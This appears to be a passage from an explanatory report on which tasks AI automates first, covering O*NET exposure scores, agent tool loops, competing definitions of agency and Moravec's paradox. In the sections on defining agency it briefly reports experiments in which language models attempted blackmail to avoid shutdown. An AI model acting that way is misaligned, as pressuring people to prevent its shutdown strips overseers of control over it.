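# Which tasks AI automates first, and whether agentic AI is an unavoidable aim of development

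## Tasks, jobs and what it means for a task to be automated

People who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) argue over two linked questions. The first is whether AI automates some kinds of work before others, and where three kinds fall in the sequence: gathering data, building world models (representations a system can use to predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions) and executing plans of many steps. The second is whether the money to be made from AI that acts on its own makes such AI a central aim of development, or even one that developers cannot avoid.

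The order in which AI automates tasks affects how strongly developers are drawn to agentic AI. If work that takes many steps of independent action pays the most, and AI can do it early, developers will aim at it soon. If AI can't do it until later, there may be years of good business in AI that only informs and advises, and developers will have less reason to build autonomous systems in the meantime. Developers also influence the order, because they choose what to train for and which software to connect, and the tasks they work on are probably automated sooner. Some limited evidence on how they choose comes from *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a survey by the AI company Cohere of the software tools that developers publish for AI agents. Across 65 occupations, what developers had built tracked experts' judgements of what AI could do but was unrelated to what workers wanted to hand over.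 The survey covers only public directories, so it misses tools that companies build for themselves.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Answering both questions requires a unit of analysis smaller than the job. Economists use the task, which Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define as a unit of work activity that produces output. They use "skill" for something that belongs to the worker. A job is a bundle of tasks. O*NET OnLine lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives, an occupation of about 2.8 million people in the United States in 2024. They include keeping records of conversations, reviewing insurance terms, selling new services, and resolving complaints by "exchanging merchandise, refunding money, or adjusting bills". A machine can take over one of these tasks without eliminating the job. A task is automated when a machine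 carries it out itself. When the machine helps a person who still does the task, economists call this augmentation.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the classic account of which tasks are automated first. It defines a task as routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how dull a person finds it. Most adults can drive through city traffic and read a scrawled cheque without effort, but both tasks are nonroutine because nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell."

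Their model fits in one equation:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $C$ is computer capital. Because $L_R$ and $C$ are added together, a computer can replace a routine worker one for one, and the wage for routine work falls with the price of computing. Their sum multiplies $L_N$, so cheaper computing also makes nonroutine work more productive. US data from 1960 to 1998 fit the prediction fairly well. From the 1970s routine labour declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive labour rose, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. The same shifts were small and insignificant in the 1960s, before computers spread. The model explains about 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from changes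 within occupations whose names stayed the same, so counting only jobs would miss it.

Autor and colleagues point out that a machine can take over a task without reproducing everything a person does, which still holds. They give the example of cash machines, which replaced much of the bank teller's work although they cannot verify a signature or make conversation. The boundary the paper draws has aged badly. In 2003 the need for explicit instructions looked like a binding constraint, and the paper mentions neural networks only in a footnote on technology under development. Today's language models learn from examples, so the absence of written rules no longer prevents a task from being automated.

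New tasks also appear as machines take over old ones. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their framework, automation displaces workers from tasks, which lowers demand for labour, but it also raises productivity, which increases that demand. Technological change also creates new tasks for workers, which they call reinstatement. The internet, for example, probably reduced work for corporate librarians and created work for web designers. Displacement and reinstatement in the US economy were about equal between 1947 and 1987, but displacement was much larger between 1987 and 2017. Knowing that AI has automated a task is therefore not enough to tell what will happen to the people who did it.

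### O*NET and exposure scores

Most researchers who rank tasks take their list from the O*NET database, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0, which appeared in August 2026 according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), contains 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupations. Workers and occupational experts rate how important, relevant and frequent each task is.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used an earlier release to build the best-known exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. These scores estimate how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half at equal quality. E0 means it would not, E1 means the model alone could do so in a chat window, and E2 means the model could do so only with additional software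 built on top of it.

Human graders rated 15 per cent of tasks as E1 and 47 per cent as either E1 or E2. GPT-4 rated 56 per cent as E1 or E2. About two thirds of the exposure that the human graders found in 2023 therefore depended on additional software, some of which did not exist yet. Not all of that software has to act on its own (image generators count towards E2, for instance), but the gap between 15 and 47 per cent is a fair first measure of how much exposure a text model alone does not account for.

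The old distinction between routine and nonroutine work is a poor guide to which occupations are exposed to AI. Exposure rises with the importance of writing and programming in an occupation and tends to be lower where manual work is more routine.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not separate augmentation from displacement or forecast when anyone will adopt the technology, and that their raters knew language models well but most of the occupations badly. They add that the analysis is largely invalid if jobs do not break down into tasks in the way the database assumes. For *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had AI models grade some 19,000 O*NET tasks on quite different criteria, and his index still correlates at 0.72 with theirs. This suggests the method is consistent, though two sets of machine-made grades could share a mistake. He also cites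 a correlation above 0.7 between the Eloundou scores and actual use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That is better evidence, but it shows only that people use AI where the scores are high, and they may well be using it for help rather than to automate the task. Older indices agree with each other much less, and one based on patents and one based on AI benchmarks correlate at only 0.31.

### How a language model becomes an agent

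The difference between E1 and E2 is easier to see with a basic understanding of language models. Developers make one in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Formally, it lowers the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over an enormous body of text. Predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of grammar, facts and programming conventions, and the network ends up encoding much of it.

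The later stage of training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from people comparing answers, which did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Researchers now apply the method to whole sequences of actions. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, uses it to train models that operate software while conversing with a user.

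A model only produces output. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model instructions, a list of tools and the request. If the model's output names a tool and the inputs for it, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit, which is 30 turns in the tests of *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), a paper on training agents. The growing text serves as short-term memory, but a model can take in only so much text at once, so longer tasks also need notes in files or a database.

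*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) prints the set-up for an airline's customer service agent. The instructions are to resolve the customer's issue efficiently and according to company policy. The tools include ones that look up a reservation, search for flights, cancel a booking, send a certificate, and transfer the customer to a human. Some of these only read records, while others change them. In a similar test with an online shop, *CAST* (2026) counts seven tools out of fifteen that write to the database. Without those seven, the same model in the same loop could tell a customer what should happen but could not carry it out.

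Developers used to connect each tool to AI models by hand. Many now use an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP, a company publishes a set of functions, called MCP tools, with a short description of each. An AI model can call these tools to read from or act on outside software.

### Four senses of "automated"

People who say AI has automated a task may mean that experts think AI could do it, that an AI system has done it in a test, that a company offers a product that does it, or that AI does it in practice without a person. The customer refund example shows how much these meanings can differ.

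Singulariki, an unofficial site that presents O*NET data, lists the complaint-and-refund task as having "exposure with tools", which matches the wording of grade E2, a judgement of what is possible. This is to be expected, since a model in a chat window can draft the apology but can't move the money. But the grade covers the whole task statement, which includes very different cases. Returning an unopened item within thirty days is routine in the 2003 sense, and ordinary software can issue the refund. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, a person or a system has to assess the claim.

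Tests soon followed, including *τ-bench* (2024) by Yao and colleagues. In it, a language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested has a shop's or an airline's database, its written policies and a set of tools. One of the shop tools takes as input the payment method that will receive a refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that refund policies are among the explicit rules the agent must follow. Typical failures, also familiar from human call centres, include giving wrong information, breaking policy and leaving a transaction half done.

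*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores for 50 of the airline tasks, with every model running on the same general-purpose agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54 per cent of them and GPT-5, on a medium setting, 30 per cent. The Opus run cost $180.49, or about $6.70 for each task it got right, which is roughly what the median US customer service representative earned in twenty minutes. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are not a current limit. The design of the test matters more, because its makers wrote each task so that policy allows exactly one correct outcome, and many real complaints are not like that.

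PayPal lists "Process a Refund" among the MCP tools it offers to AI agents, and Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server through which agents can act on that company's payment system. These products handle the payment step, but the agent or a person must first decide whether the customer should get the money back. Cohere makes the same distinction when it counts tools. It does not count a function as performing a recorded task if the function only handles one piece of the task or informs the person doing it. PolicyLayer's *create_refund*, a vendor's assessment of the Stripe refund tool, rates it a critical risk and recommends human approval. Such vendors have a reason to stress danger, but a shop that follows the advice still has to pay someone to approve the refunds.

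Evidence is thinnest on how much AI automates in practice. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) proposes a measure called observed exposure, using data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A job scores higher if AI could in theory speed up its tasks and those tasks also appear often in work-related use, with automated use given extra weight. Yanatma (2026) reported for Euronews that the gap between theory and use was wide. Customer service is one of the jobs where the gap has closed furthest, with representatives scoring above 70 per cent, second only to programmers, according to CMSWire. The score describes an occupation's tasks and reflects the customers of one AI company, so it does not mean that 70 per cent of refunds are issued without human involvement. A request that reaches the model through a firm's own software may still have to wait for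 a supervisor.

Which task is automated first therefore depends on what "automated" means. In practice, booking a flight came well before the refund, since travellers were booking on websites long before language models existed. Its place in the exposure grades is unclear, because Eloundou and colleagues found that their raters and GPT-4 had trouble grading tasks like making reservations, which existing technology could already do. *τ-bench* includes both tasks in the same airline test, so neither comes first there. Drafting a letter became possible before the refund, because a model can write one without being connected to any other system. Whether it also came first in practice depends on whether somebody still reads the letter before it goes out.

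The same problem appears across whole occupations. Cohere compared the Eloundou scores with the tools that developers had published for 178 occupations and found a correlation of 0.54. Cohere calls this strong, which is fair for two such different kinds of evidence, but it leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained. The scores had no value in predicting whether the tools reached a job's routine, peripheral tasks or its specialised, core ones. They can therefore indicate very roughly which occupations will be automated earlier, but they are a poor guide to which tasks within an occupation will be automated first.

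## What counts as an agentic task

People usually call a task agentic when its steps can't be listed beforehand because what to do next depends on the results so far. To fix a bug, for example, a programmer changes something, runs the tests, and uses the results to decide what to try next. A routine refund for an unopened item doesn't need an agent, because software can handle it by following the shop's rule.

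People also call systems "agentic", in two senses that are easy to confuse. Some mean that a system can plan and act over many steps when someone gives it a job. Others mean that it has standing goals, which it would pursue even if no one asked. Translating a menu doesn't become an agentic task because the model doing it could also run a shop. A system also doesn't need standing goals to do agentic work, since the goal can come with the request and end when the work is finished.

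*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about liability, makes a stronger claim, that today's AI systems already have goals of their own. One reason it gives is that a model with a task will work out subgoals that nobody specified. This is good evidence that models can plan, but weak evidence that they have lasting goals of their own, because a subgoal that serves an assigned task has no purpose once the task is over. The article also cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. These are more relevant to the claim, though the behaviour depended on the conditions the experimenters set up.

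*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, found that the term "agent" still has no widely accepted meaning. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that pays refunds overnight by following fixed steps fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because no language model chooses the steps.

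### Planning with a model of the world

Carlsmith (2021) gives a more exact definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to identify the kind of thinking that could lead an AI system to seek power over people. In his terms, a system does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. One of his standard examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes suit what they want from the trip.

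Carlsmith's definition covers any machine whose behaviour can be predicted well by assuming it works this way, even if it does not literally do so inside. The definition also leaves out much that people associate with agents. The system does not need an explicit objective function (a formula that scores outcomes), and its objectives can be short-term and change with circumstances. It does not have to learn while it operates, and it can consist of many parts, none of which plans by itself. It does not have to run continuously either, so a system that plans only after someone hands it a task, or only to take a single action, still qualifies.

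MuZero counts as an agentic planner because it learns a model of games such as chess and Go and uses it to plan its moves. Various self-driving cars also count, as far as he understands them. A thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature, and a forest fire consistently burns things down, but neither counts because neither has a model to plan with. He is undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex strategies over long games, but it might do so without representing their long-term consequences.

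A language model that merely generates the text of a business plan does not count as an agentic planner, because it isn't using the plan to choose actions that promote an objective. Yet Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may be an agentic planner. Two systems could therefore produce identical business plans and only one of them would count. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty. Outward behaviour can mislead about internal processes, so it is hard to tell whether a system has agency without studying its mechanism. This is less of a problem for classifying tasks, because anyone who knows a job well can usually say whether it requires planning, acting and adjusting without examining the inner workings of whatever does it.

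Carlsmith adds another property, strategic awareness. A planner has it if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the wider world. Roughly, it should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board, and he thinks self-driving cars lack it too. A current language model can write sensible predictions for both cases, but it must also use this knowledge when it plans. The blackmail experiments suggest that some models sometimes do.

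Driving appears to require planning without strategic awareness. Carlsmith also names tasks that seem to require neither, such as translating languages and classifying proteins. He makes this claim only about 2021 levels of performance and leaves open what methods might emerge if developers pushed performance much further.

### Agency by degrees

Other researchers treat agency as something a system can have more or less of. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

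- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or on predictions that reach far ahead.

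In a literature review, a person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the findings. WebGPT, an early model that could browse the web, could start from the topic and do some of these steps alone. The task is the same in both cases, but WebGPT makes some of the choices that the person would otherwise make.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Goal complexity rises from a single goal a system can pursue directly, through goals it must break into subgoals, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A limited effect on the physical world therefore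 scores 3, the same as a moderate effect through human intermediaries.

A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but only 2 for generality, because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 4 for goal complexity and 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality. The same model can score very differently if developers give it different tools or a different environment.

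*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user. Its five levels describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and computer, and with the same request from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

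At level 1 the user plans and searches, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on request. At level 2 they divide up a shared plan, with the agent reading reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the agent does the work but asks the user for advice on which literature to explore. At level 4 it interrupts the user only when it needs something such as a password or approval of the format. At level 5 it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis, and the user can only watch the activity log or switch the agent off.

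Developers therefore choose the user's role in a product, and neither the task nor the agent's ability determines it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agent products and found that the level can vary a lot within a single product. Ordinary chat is at level 1, while a "deep research" mode can reach levels 3 to 5.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test for how much human involvement an agent needs. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If it misses a chosen success rate, they allow user approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The result would apply only to that agent and those tasks, but it would be closer to what people want to know about automation than a success rate alone.

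### Dividing agency between people and machines

Agentic work requires a goal, knowledge of the situation, a way of choosing actions and the means to carry them out, but one system does not have to supply all four. In a small shop, the owner can set the goal and a sales database can record what is running low. A language model can then work out what to order, and the owner can place the orders. Running the shop is agentic work even though no machine in it acts on its own. If the owner gives the model access to the ordering account, the model becomes an agent to some degree, even though its planning has not improved. Alternatively, the owner can decide what to buy and an AI system can deal with the suppliers.

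As long as the model only recommends orders, it augments the owner's work rather than automating it. So evidence that AI systems plan well is not yet evidence that they have automated the tasks that need planning.

### Six tasks on the same scales

The graded scales describe systems, but they can also describe tasks if each score is the minimum a system would need to finish the task without help. The table applies them to six tasks, and the scores are rough judgements. It uses words to score the characteristics from Chan and colleagues, and numbers to score the dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The last row gives one plausible role for the user in each task.

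| | Translating a document | Classifying a protein | Rule-bound refund | Research report from the web | Fixing a software bug | Running a small shop for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Underspecification | High | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Directness of impact | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High | High |
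| Long-term planning | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 2 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Goal complexity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User's role | Operator | Observer | Approver | Consultant | Approver | Approver |

Underspecification is a poor guide by itself. Translation scores high because nobody can write down how to translate well, and the refund is the only task that scores low. Goal-directedness also gives odd results if one takes "quantifiable objective" literally. A protein classifier scores high because its developers train it to reduce an error rate, while a research report scores low because no number measures how good it is. Long-term planning, autonomy and goal complexity follow the top row much more closely, partly because they measure similar things, so the match isn't independent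 support for any of them.

The refund gets a range for efficacy because a payment system fits none of the three kinds of environment that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish: simulated, physical, and ones where the system acts through people. The software moves real money without a human, but it doesn't act on anything physical.

In protein classification, the user is an observer, because a laboratory can run a classifier over a million sequences with nobody involved. Feng and colleagues give a similar example, an agent that has only a calculator and runs all day in the background. They class it as low in agency and high in autonomy. Chan and colleagues call many factory robots highly autonomous but say they lack agency, because the robots affect only the product they are making.

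### Where the accounts disagree

Different accounts of agency rank AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 in opposite orders. For Carlsmith, AlphaGo is clearly an agentic planner, while the output of a language model like GPT-3 doesn't show whether it plans at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score ChatGPT-3.5 higher than AlphaGo on efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and lower only on autonomy. Carlsmith is interested in how a system arrives at its output, whereas much of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile concerns how widely a system can be useful and how much it can affect. That is reasonable to grade for regulators, but it is a different property from the one Carlsmith is interested in.

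Some accounts also require learning. Lassiter and Bent count learning and adaptation among five dimensions of agency, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires adaptation, along with generating actions and having a model of their outcomes. It grades that model by whether it covers what tends to occur together, what an action would cause, or, at the highest grade, what would have happened otherwise. The paper's lowest grade of adaptation, "contextual", would presumably include an AI model that tries something else after reading a failed test. If so, the paper's definition is closer than it looks to Carlsmith's, which doesn't require learning during operation.

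Even accounts that use similar levels don't match well. Staufer and colleagues equate level 3 on the autonomy scale in the table with the level at which the user is a collaborator. But a level 3 system does most tasks by itself and needs input only for critical decisions, so the user's role seems closer to that of a consultant or an approver.

The most consequential dispute is whether an agent must be able to change anything outside itself. Carlsmith says it need not, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something that cannot influence its environment is not an agent. The index compiled by Staufer and colleagues includes only products that have write access to a computer and can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, without step-by-step instructions. This would exclude a research system that could only read the web, although its report might be just as good as one from a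 system with write access.

If a task must change the outside world to count as agentic, AI that only researches and advises never does agentic tasks, however much planning the research takes. Agentic tasks would then come late partly by definition, because they would need permissions that advisory work does not. It seems better to count web research as agentic and use the record to find out when AI systems learned to do it.

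### Cutting tasks into smaller pieces

One objection to sorting tasks this way is that the result depends on how finely the tasks are divided. A bug fix can be divided into opening a file, running a test and changing a line, none of which is agentic. Classifying a protein isn't agentic either, but it can be a small part of developing a drug, which takes years of planning. The autonomy scale in the table has the same problem. Level 1 means that a system can do a single automated task, but running a shop for a month could count as one task or several thousand.

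*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices about where the system ends and its surroundings begin, how to tell whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, a refund program on its own follows a rule, but the program and the manager who rewrites that rule whenever fraud rises together form a system that plans and adapts.

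The boundaries of AI systems are often unclear. Arbel and colleagues point out that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of running copies and different models. They cite the claim by Kimi K2.5's developer that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. One sub-agent might run a single search while the whole ensemble produces a report.

The objection is right that a single keystroke is neither agentic nor non-agentic. But cutting up a task does not remove the need for agency. Before step $t$, whoever is doing the work has the request $x$, the actions taken so far and the results of each:

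$$h_t = (x, a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Finishing the task requires a way to choose the next action from this history, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. Dividing the task into steps gives the separate actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$, each of which may be trivial, but it doesn't give $\pi$. For the rule-bound refund, the people who wrote the refund policy have already supplied $\pi$. A translator can list the paragraphs at the start and work through them, because the result of one rarely changes which comes next. In a bug fix, the next file to open depends on how the last test failed, and nobody has written a rule that covers the possibilities. If a developer hands an AI system one step at a time, the developer, not the system, is doing the agentic task.

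This answer is limited because, in principle, somebody could write out $\pi$ for any finite task as an enormous flowchart. A task is therefore agentic only if nobody has supplied the steps and nobody could do so with reasonable effort, which makes being agentic a matter of degree. A task can also stop being agentic. When a company works out a complete procedure for something that used to need judgement, the work itself has changed, not just its description.

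Some business software comes close to this. HubSpot sells a builder for workflow agents, which Staufer and colleagues place at levels 1 to 3 while users are configuring an agent and at level 5 once an event in the company's data can trigger that agent. People make many of the choices at the design stage, so we can infer little from the finished agent's high level about how much it has to work out for itself.

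Bundling needs a different solution, which is to fix the unit of work before comparing tasks. A sensible unit is a piece of work with a result that someone would recognise and ask for, such as a translated contract, a protein's class or a repaired program. Classifying a protein is then one task even when it is done for a drug programme. Without a fixed unit, two people could agree on everything AI has done and still disagree about whether it has automated agentic work, because one counts successful tool calls while the other counts profitable months.

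### The working definition

From here on, "agentic task" means a task that requires choosing and carrying out a series of actions towards a goal, and adjusting them in response to results, without being given the steps. Agentic capabilities are the abilities these tasks draw on, including planning, using tools, keeping track of what has happened and recovering from errors. An agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with limited human direction, and systems can be agents to varying degrees.

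The research report, the bug fix and the shop are agentic tasks by this definition, and the shop is the most agentic of the three. Opening a web page counts as an action even if it changes nothing on the web. Translation, protein classification and the rule-bound refund are not agentic. A refund for a damaged parcel could be agentic or not, depending on how it is decided. If the policy is to request a photograph and pay, a program can follow it. If someone has to question the customer, check with the courier and decide what to believe, the task is agentic.

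The definition leaves out directness of impact, which affects how much harm a mistake does and whether a person insists on approving each action. Both can delay automation even when a system plans well enough. The definition also leaves out the world model that Carlsmith includes in his. Disagreements about the order of automation are partly about whether AI systems must build such models before they can carry out long plans, so the definition shouldn't assume an answer.

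## What makes a task easy or hard to automate

Needing agency is only one property that might delay a task's automation. Researchers have proposed four other factors: how long ago humans evolved the skill, how much training data exists, how easily someone can check the result, and whether people already do the work inside software. These factors often occur together. All four make programming easier to automate, and most make plumbing harder, so neither example helps much in working out which factors matter. Tasks that some factors make easier to automate and others make harder are more useful.

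A simpler way to forecast is to assume that AI will spread from the tasks it can do now to similar ones. Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gives reasons to distrust this method in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). A table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng made in 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could specify the problem, and this failed for the same reason as the 2003 boundary between routine and nonroutine work. Abilities can also appear abruptly. For example, models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Erdil thinks extrapolation is fine for tasks that AI already does passably, but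 for the rest he would ask what makes the task inherently difficult.

### How long ago the skill evolved

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought evolution explained this, because the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. Abstract thought, he argued, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because humans have not mastered it yet. People now call the observation Moravec's paradox and often shorten it to the claim that what is hard for humans is easy for AI and vice versa.

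Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thought the explanation was incomplete. Communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information with each other much faster than people do. His own version starts with how much evolution could have built into the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they hold about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. (At two bits per pair the raw figure is 750 megabytes, but the brain's figure is more than 100,000 times larger either way.)

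Genes therefore can't list the strength of every connection in the brain, the equivalent of a neural network's weights. They can specify the brain's layout, how it learns and some basic instincts, and the person has to learn the rest. So what evolution did was more like designing a network and its training method than training the network.

Erdil then estimates how much computing that learning takes. He assumes a brain performs the equivalent of $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per second. Over the roughly $10^9$ seconds it takes a person to reach 30, that comes to $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. The leading AI systems are already trained with at least that many, and on much more data than any person sees. He infers that the brain must have a better algorithm for the tasks people still do better. Evolution could have produced one only if it had a long time and if improvement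 at the task helped an animal reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Scientific reasoning is too recent to meet the first. Communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if the rest of its species is bad at it.

Erdil also thinks heavy selection leaves people with similar abilities. Nearly everyone walks well, while some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. He thinks people mistake skills that everyone has for easy ones, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling muscles, when the true order is the reverse. He therefore expects AI to automate a task earlier when equal training leaves a wider gap between the median person and the best people.

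In December 2024 he applied this to the economy. He expected AI to automate the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science (including AI research) relatively early, along with software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expected that the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would take longer to automate. He gave no dates, so his forecast can be tested only on the order.

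Almost two years later, the prediction about software looks right, though it wasn't a daring one, since models could already program in 2024. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and engineers do more than write code, but AI does nothing like that share of the work in any manual trade.

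The prediction about research is partly right. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. Results in other fields are less clear. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results.

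Erdil's prediction about art is harder to judge, because image generators already existed when he wrote and he set no standard for success. A company with human managers doesn't refute him either, since he expected people to keep those roles for legal and social reasons while AI made them more productive. Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons are still at work, as he expected. Driving fits his view less well, because it needs constant perception and quick control, yet driverless cars are on the roads. But progress was slow, as Waymo started testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago.

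#### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox, saying that nobody has ever tested it and that it appears true because AI researchers only discuss some tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and computers, so nobody writes papers about them. Picking hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. Leaving out these two groups leaves only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Among those tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for computers will have a strong negative correlation, whether or not they do across all tasks.

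He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that AI could master without the older ones. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in closed settings with complete rules and failed outside them, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until it improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

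The selection argument is strong against the popular slogan but weaker against Erdil, who denies that difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI are unrelated. He also named occupations in advance, and people did that work for pay long before AI researchers took an interest in it. Vision is a bigger problem for him, because evolution has selected for it heavily over a long time, so by his theory it should have been hard to automate. His theory also counts data, so he can reply that AI had far more labelled images to learn from than any child. But if he can use either evolutionary age or data to explain a result after the fact, the theory can fit almost any result.

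Part of Erdil's argument is also close to circular. His main evidence that evolution found superior algorithms for perception and movement is that AI does badly at them, which he admits is not decisive. The rule about variation also has a measurement problem. One commenter on his essay pointed to Olympic gymnasts, whom hardly anyone could match however much they practiced. Another replied that walking and running are fairer examples, because a random thirty-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times the record. But marathon times and chess results have no common unit, so it is unclear which skill varies more.

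A fair test would start with a random sample of tasks from a list such as O*NET, so that researchers' interests do not decide what counts. Raters who don't know AI's record would score each task on the age of the skills it uses ($A$), the available data ($D$), verifiability ($V$) and how far the work happens in software ($S$). Someone would then fix a standard for each task and record when AI met it. A standard model for such data is

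$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{\beta_A A_i + \beta_D D_i + \beta_V V_i + \beta_S S_i}$$

where $\lambda_i(t)$ is the rate at which AI reaches the standard on task $i$ at time $t$, if it hasn't already, and $\lambda_0(t)$ represents general progress. If $\beta_A$ stays clearly negative with the other three properties in the model, evolutionary age matters in its own right. If it falls to about zero, age was only a stand-in for the others.

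Schaal has done something like the rating half of this test. He used AI models to score O*NET tasks on variation between people, abundance of data, tacit knowledge (what workers know but can't easily put into words) and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, engineering and science ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least. This ranking closely matches Erdil's list, but Schaal built the index from Erdil's theory and concedes that examples in his instructions to the models may have raised the scores for software. He did not do the half that could prove the theory wrong, which is to compare the scores with the dates when AI learned to do the tasks.

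### Training data

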